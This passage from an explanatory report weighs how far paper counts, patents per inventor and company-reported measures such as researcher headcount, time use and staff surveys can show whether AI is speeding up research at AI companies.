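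Sorting papers by employer is also error-prone. In a check of 100 records, three language models were between 86% and 91% accurate on the first pass, so Maganur and Kejriwal added a second pass based on email addresses. One of their examples is a paper by two researchers at Arizona State University and one at IBM. The model correctly labelled it as mixed, but also listed "Computer Science Engineering" as an academic institution.

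Whole counting credits IBM with one paper for that work, while fractional counting credits it with a third of a paper. The choice matters for companies because they publish so much joint work. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the share of papers with industry collaboration at around 25% in the subfield it calls AI, which it separates from machine learning, vision and language. If a company sponsors more students and co-authors more papers with universities, its papers per employee rise even if its own staff work no faster.

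Papers per employee is an unreliable measure of researcher productivity. A company with 4,000 employees, 800 of them researchers, and 200 papers a year has 0.05 papers per employee and 0.25 per researcher. If it hires 2,000 salespeople, papers per employee fall by a third while papers per researcher stay the same. AI companies have been adding product, sales and infrastructure staff, so papers per employee would tend to fall even if every researcher became more productive. Dividing by researchers alone would fix this, but outsiders have to estimate their number from job titles, and at these companies a "member of technical staff" can be a researcher or someone who maintains a payment system.

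Brand says private laboratories may have had most of the gains from AI so far, though he doubts it. Public paper counts could not show whether he is right, because the laboratories with the best tools also withhold the most research.

### Patents per inventor

Patents seem to avoid some of these problems. Every application names its inventors, so an analyst can calculate applications per inventor without guessing how many researchers a company has, and filing fees discourage the weakest ideas. The biggest drawback is the delay before applications become public, because the technology changes every few months.

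Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date. In December 2026, an analyst can see most applications first filed up to about June 2025, and hardly any filed later. If a company filed 100 applications spread evenly over 2025, the analyst would find around 50 and might conclude that filings had halved. The published applications barely reach the period when coding agents began to spread. Grants often come two years or more after filing, and their yearly number also depends on how many examiners the office employs. The safest method is to count applications by earliest filing date and stop 18 months before the day of the count. Even this misses some American applications, because an applicant who doesn't file abroad can ask the office to keep an application secret until it grants the patent.

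Companies can also file more patents without having made more inventions. A large portfolio helps a company block competitors, bargain over licences and discourage lawsuits, so a change of legal strategy can double filings in a year. A company may never file for a patent on a method for training models, because competitors could use the method in their own data centres without anyone finding out. That makes a patent hard to enforce and secrecy more attractive. Filings can therefore fall while research speeds up.

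One invention can also lead to many documents. A company that wants protection in the United States, Europe, China and Japan files four applications, and it may later split one of them into several. Analysts therefore count patent families, which group all applications for the same invention. Many lists of AI patents include any invention that uses machine learning, such as a camera that detects faulty welds, whose inventors may not work in the field. A narrower list would start from G06N, the international patent class for computing based on specific models, which includes neural networks.

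Patents per inventor has the same problems as papers per author. Fractional counting of patent families corrects for growing teams, but the denominator still leaves out anyone who filed nothing. LLMs can draft claims and descriptions as easily as they draft papers, which makes it easier to file on a minor idea. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an inventor must be a person, so if an AI system does most of the inventive work, the people named on the application get all the credit and their measured output rises. An indicator of AI-driven productivity should arguably count that increase, but it can do so only if applicants are willing to file on such inventions.

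Patents per inventor may eventually be a slow but useful check on other measures, especially for companies that publish few papers. As of the end of 2026, they can't yet show much about coding agents.

### Measures that companies could report

Better evidence would have to come from the companies, and Chan and colleagues' fourteen measures are a list of what they could collect. Six of them bear directly on output per researcher:

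| Measure | What the company records | How it can mislead | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority by team, and the spread of individual performance | Hiring also follows funding and strategy | Estimate numbers from public profiles such as LinkedIn |
| Use of time | Hours spent coding, analysing results, directing AI and checking its work | Misses thinking away from the screen | Build the tracking software |
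| Staff surveys | Speed gains and hours saved for each kind of task | People misjudge their own speed | Design the questions |
| Division of computing power | Shares for training, experiments and the company's own use of AI | Also shifts with customer demand | Estimate it roughly from spending |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Rises with chip prices and larger training runs | Little without company accounts |
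| Defects in AI-generated work | Errors found, sorted by how much human review the work had | Companies define defects differently | Little without internal records |

Headcount is the easiest of these for outsiders to find, but a research team could shrink or grow as AI improves. Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring how performance varies within a company, using goals met, commits, salaries or computing budgets. If a few researchers far outperform their colleagues, AI tools may be helping some people much more than others. Commits are a poor measure because a researcher who delegates everything to agents will have thousands of them.

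Records of how researchers spend their time would show changes that output counts miss. If a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and now spends five hours writing instructions for agents and ten hours checking their output, the researcher has saved five hours a week. The AI may have written all the code, and that 100% share would suggest a far larger gain.

Surveys are the cheapest measure, and Anthropic already reports one in the documentation for its models. In late 2025 it asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate the job of a junior machine learning researcher. Chan and colleagues' questions are more detailed, but they warn that asking about individual tasks can miss the largest gains. Once AI has fully taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. Asking about a fixed list of tasks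 every year would reduce this problem.

None of these measures is easy to verify from outside. A company that fears regulation could understate how much it has automated, and one that is looking for investors could overstate it. Companies may also hesitate to publish before their competitors do, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a collective action problem. They suggest voluntary commitments across the industry or information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange. Chan and colleagues favour confidential reports to governments for the most sensitive figures, which could be combined into totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide a sharp acceleration at one company behind slower progress at the others.

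The best ratio available from public data is probably progress in compute efficiency divided by estimated researcher headcount. It would at least measure an outcome instead of counting documents. But it couldn't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of more processors for experiments, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their processors among uses.
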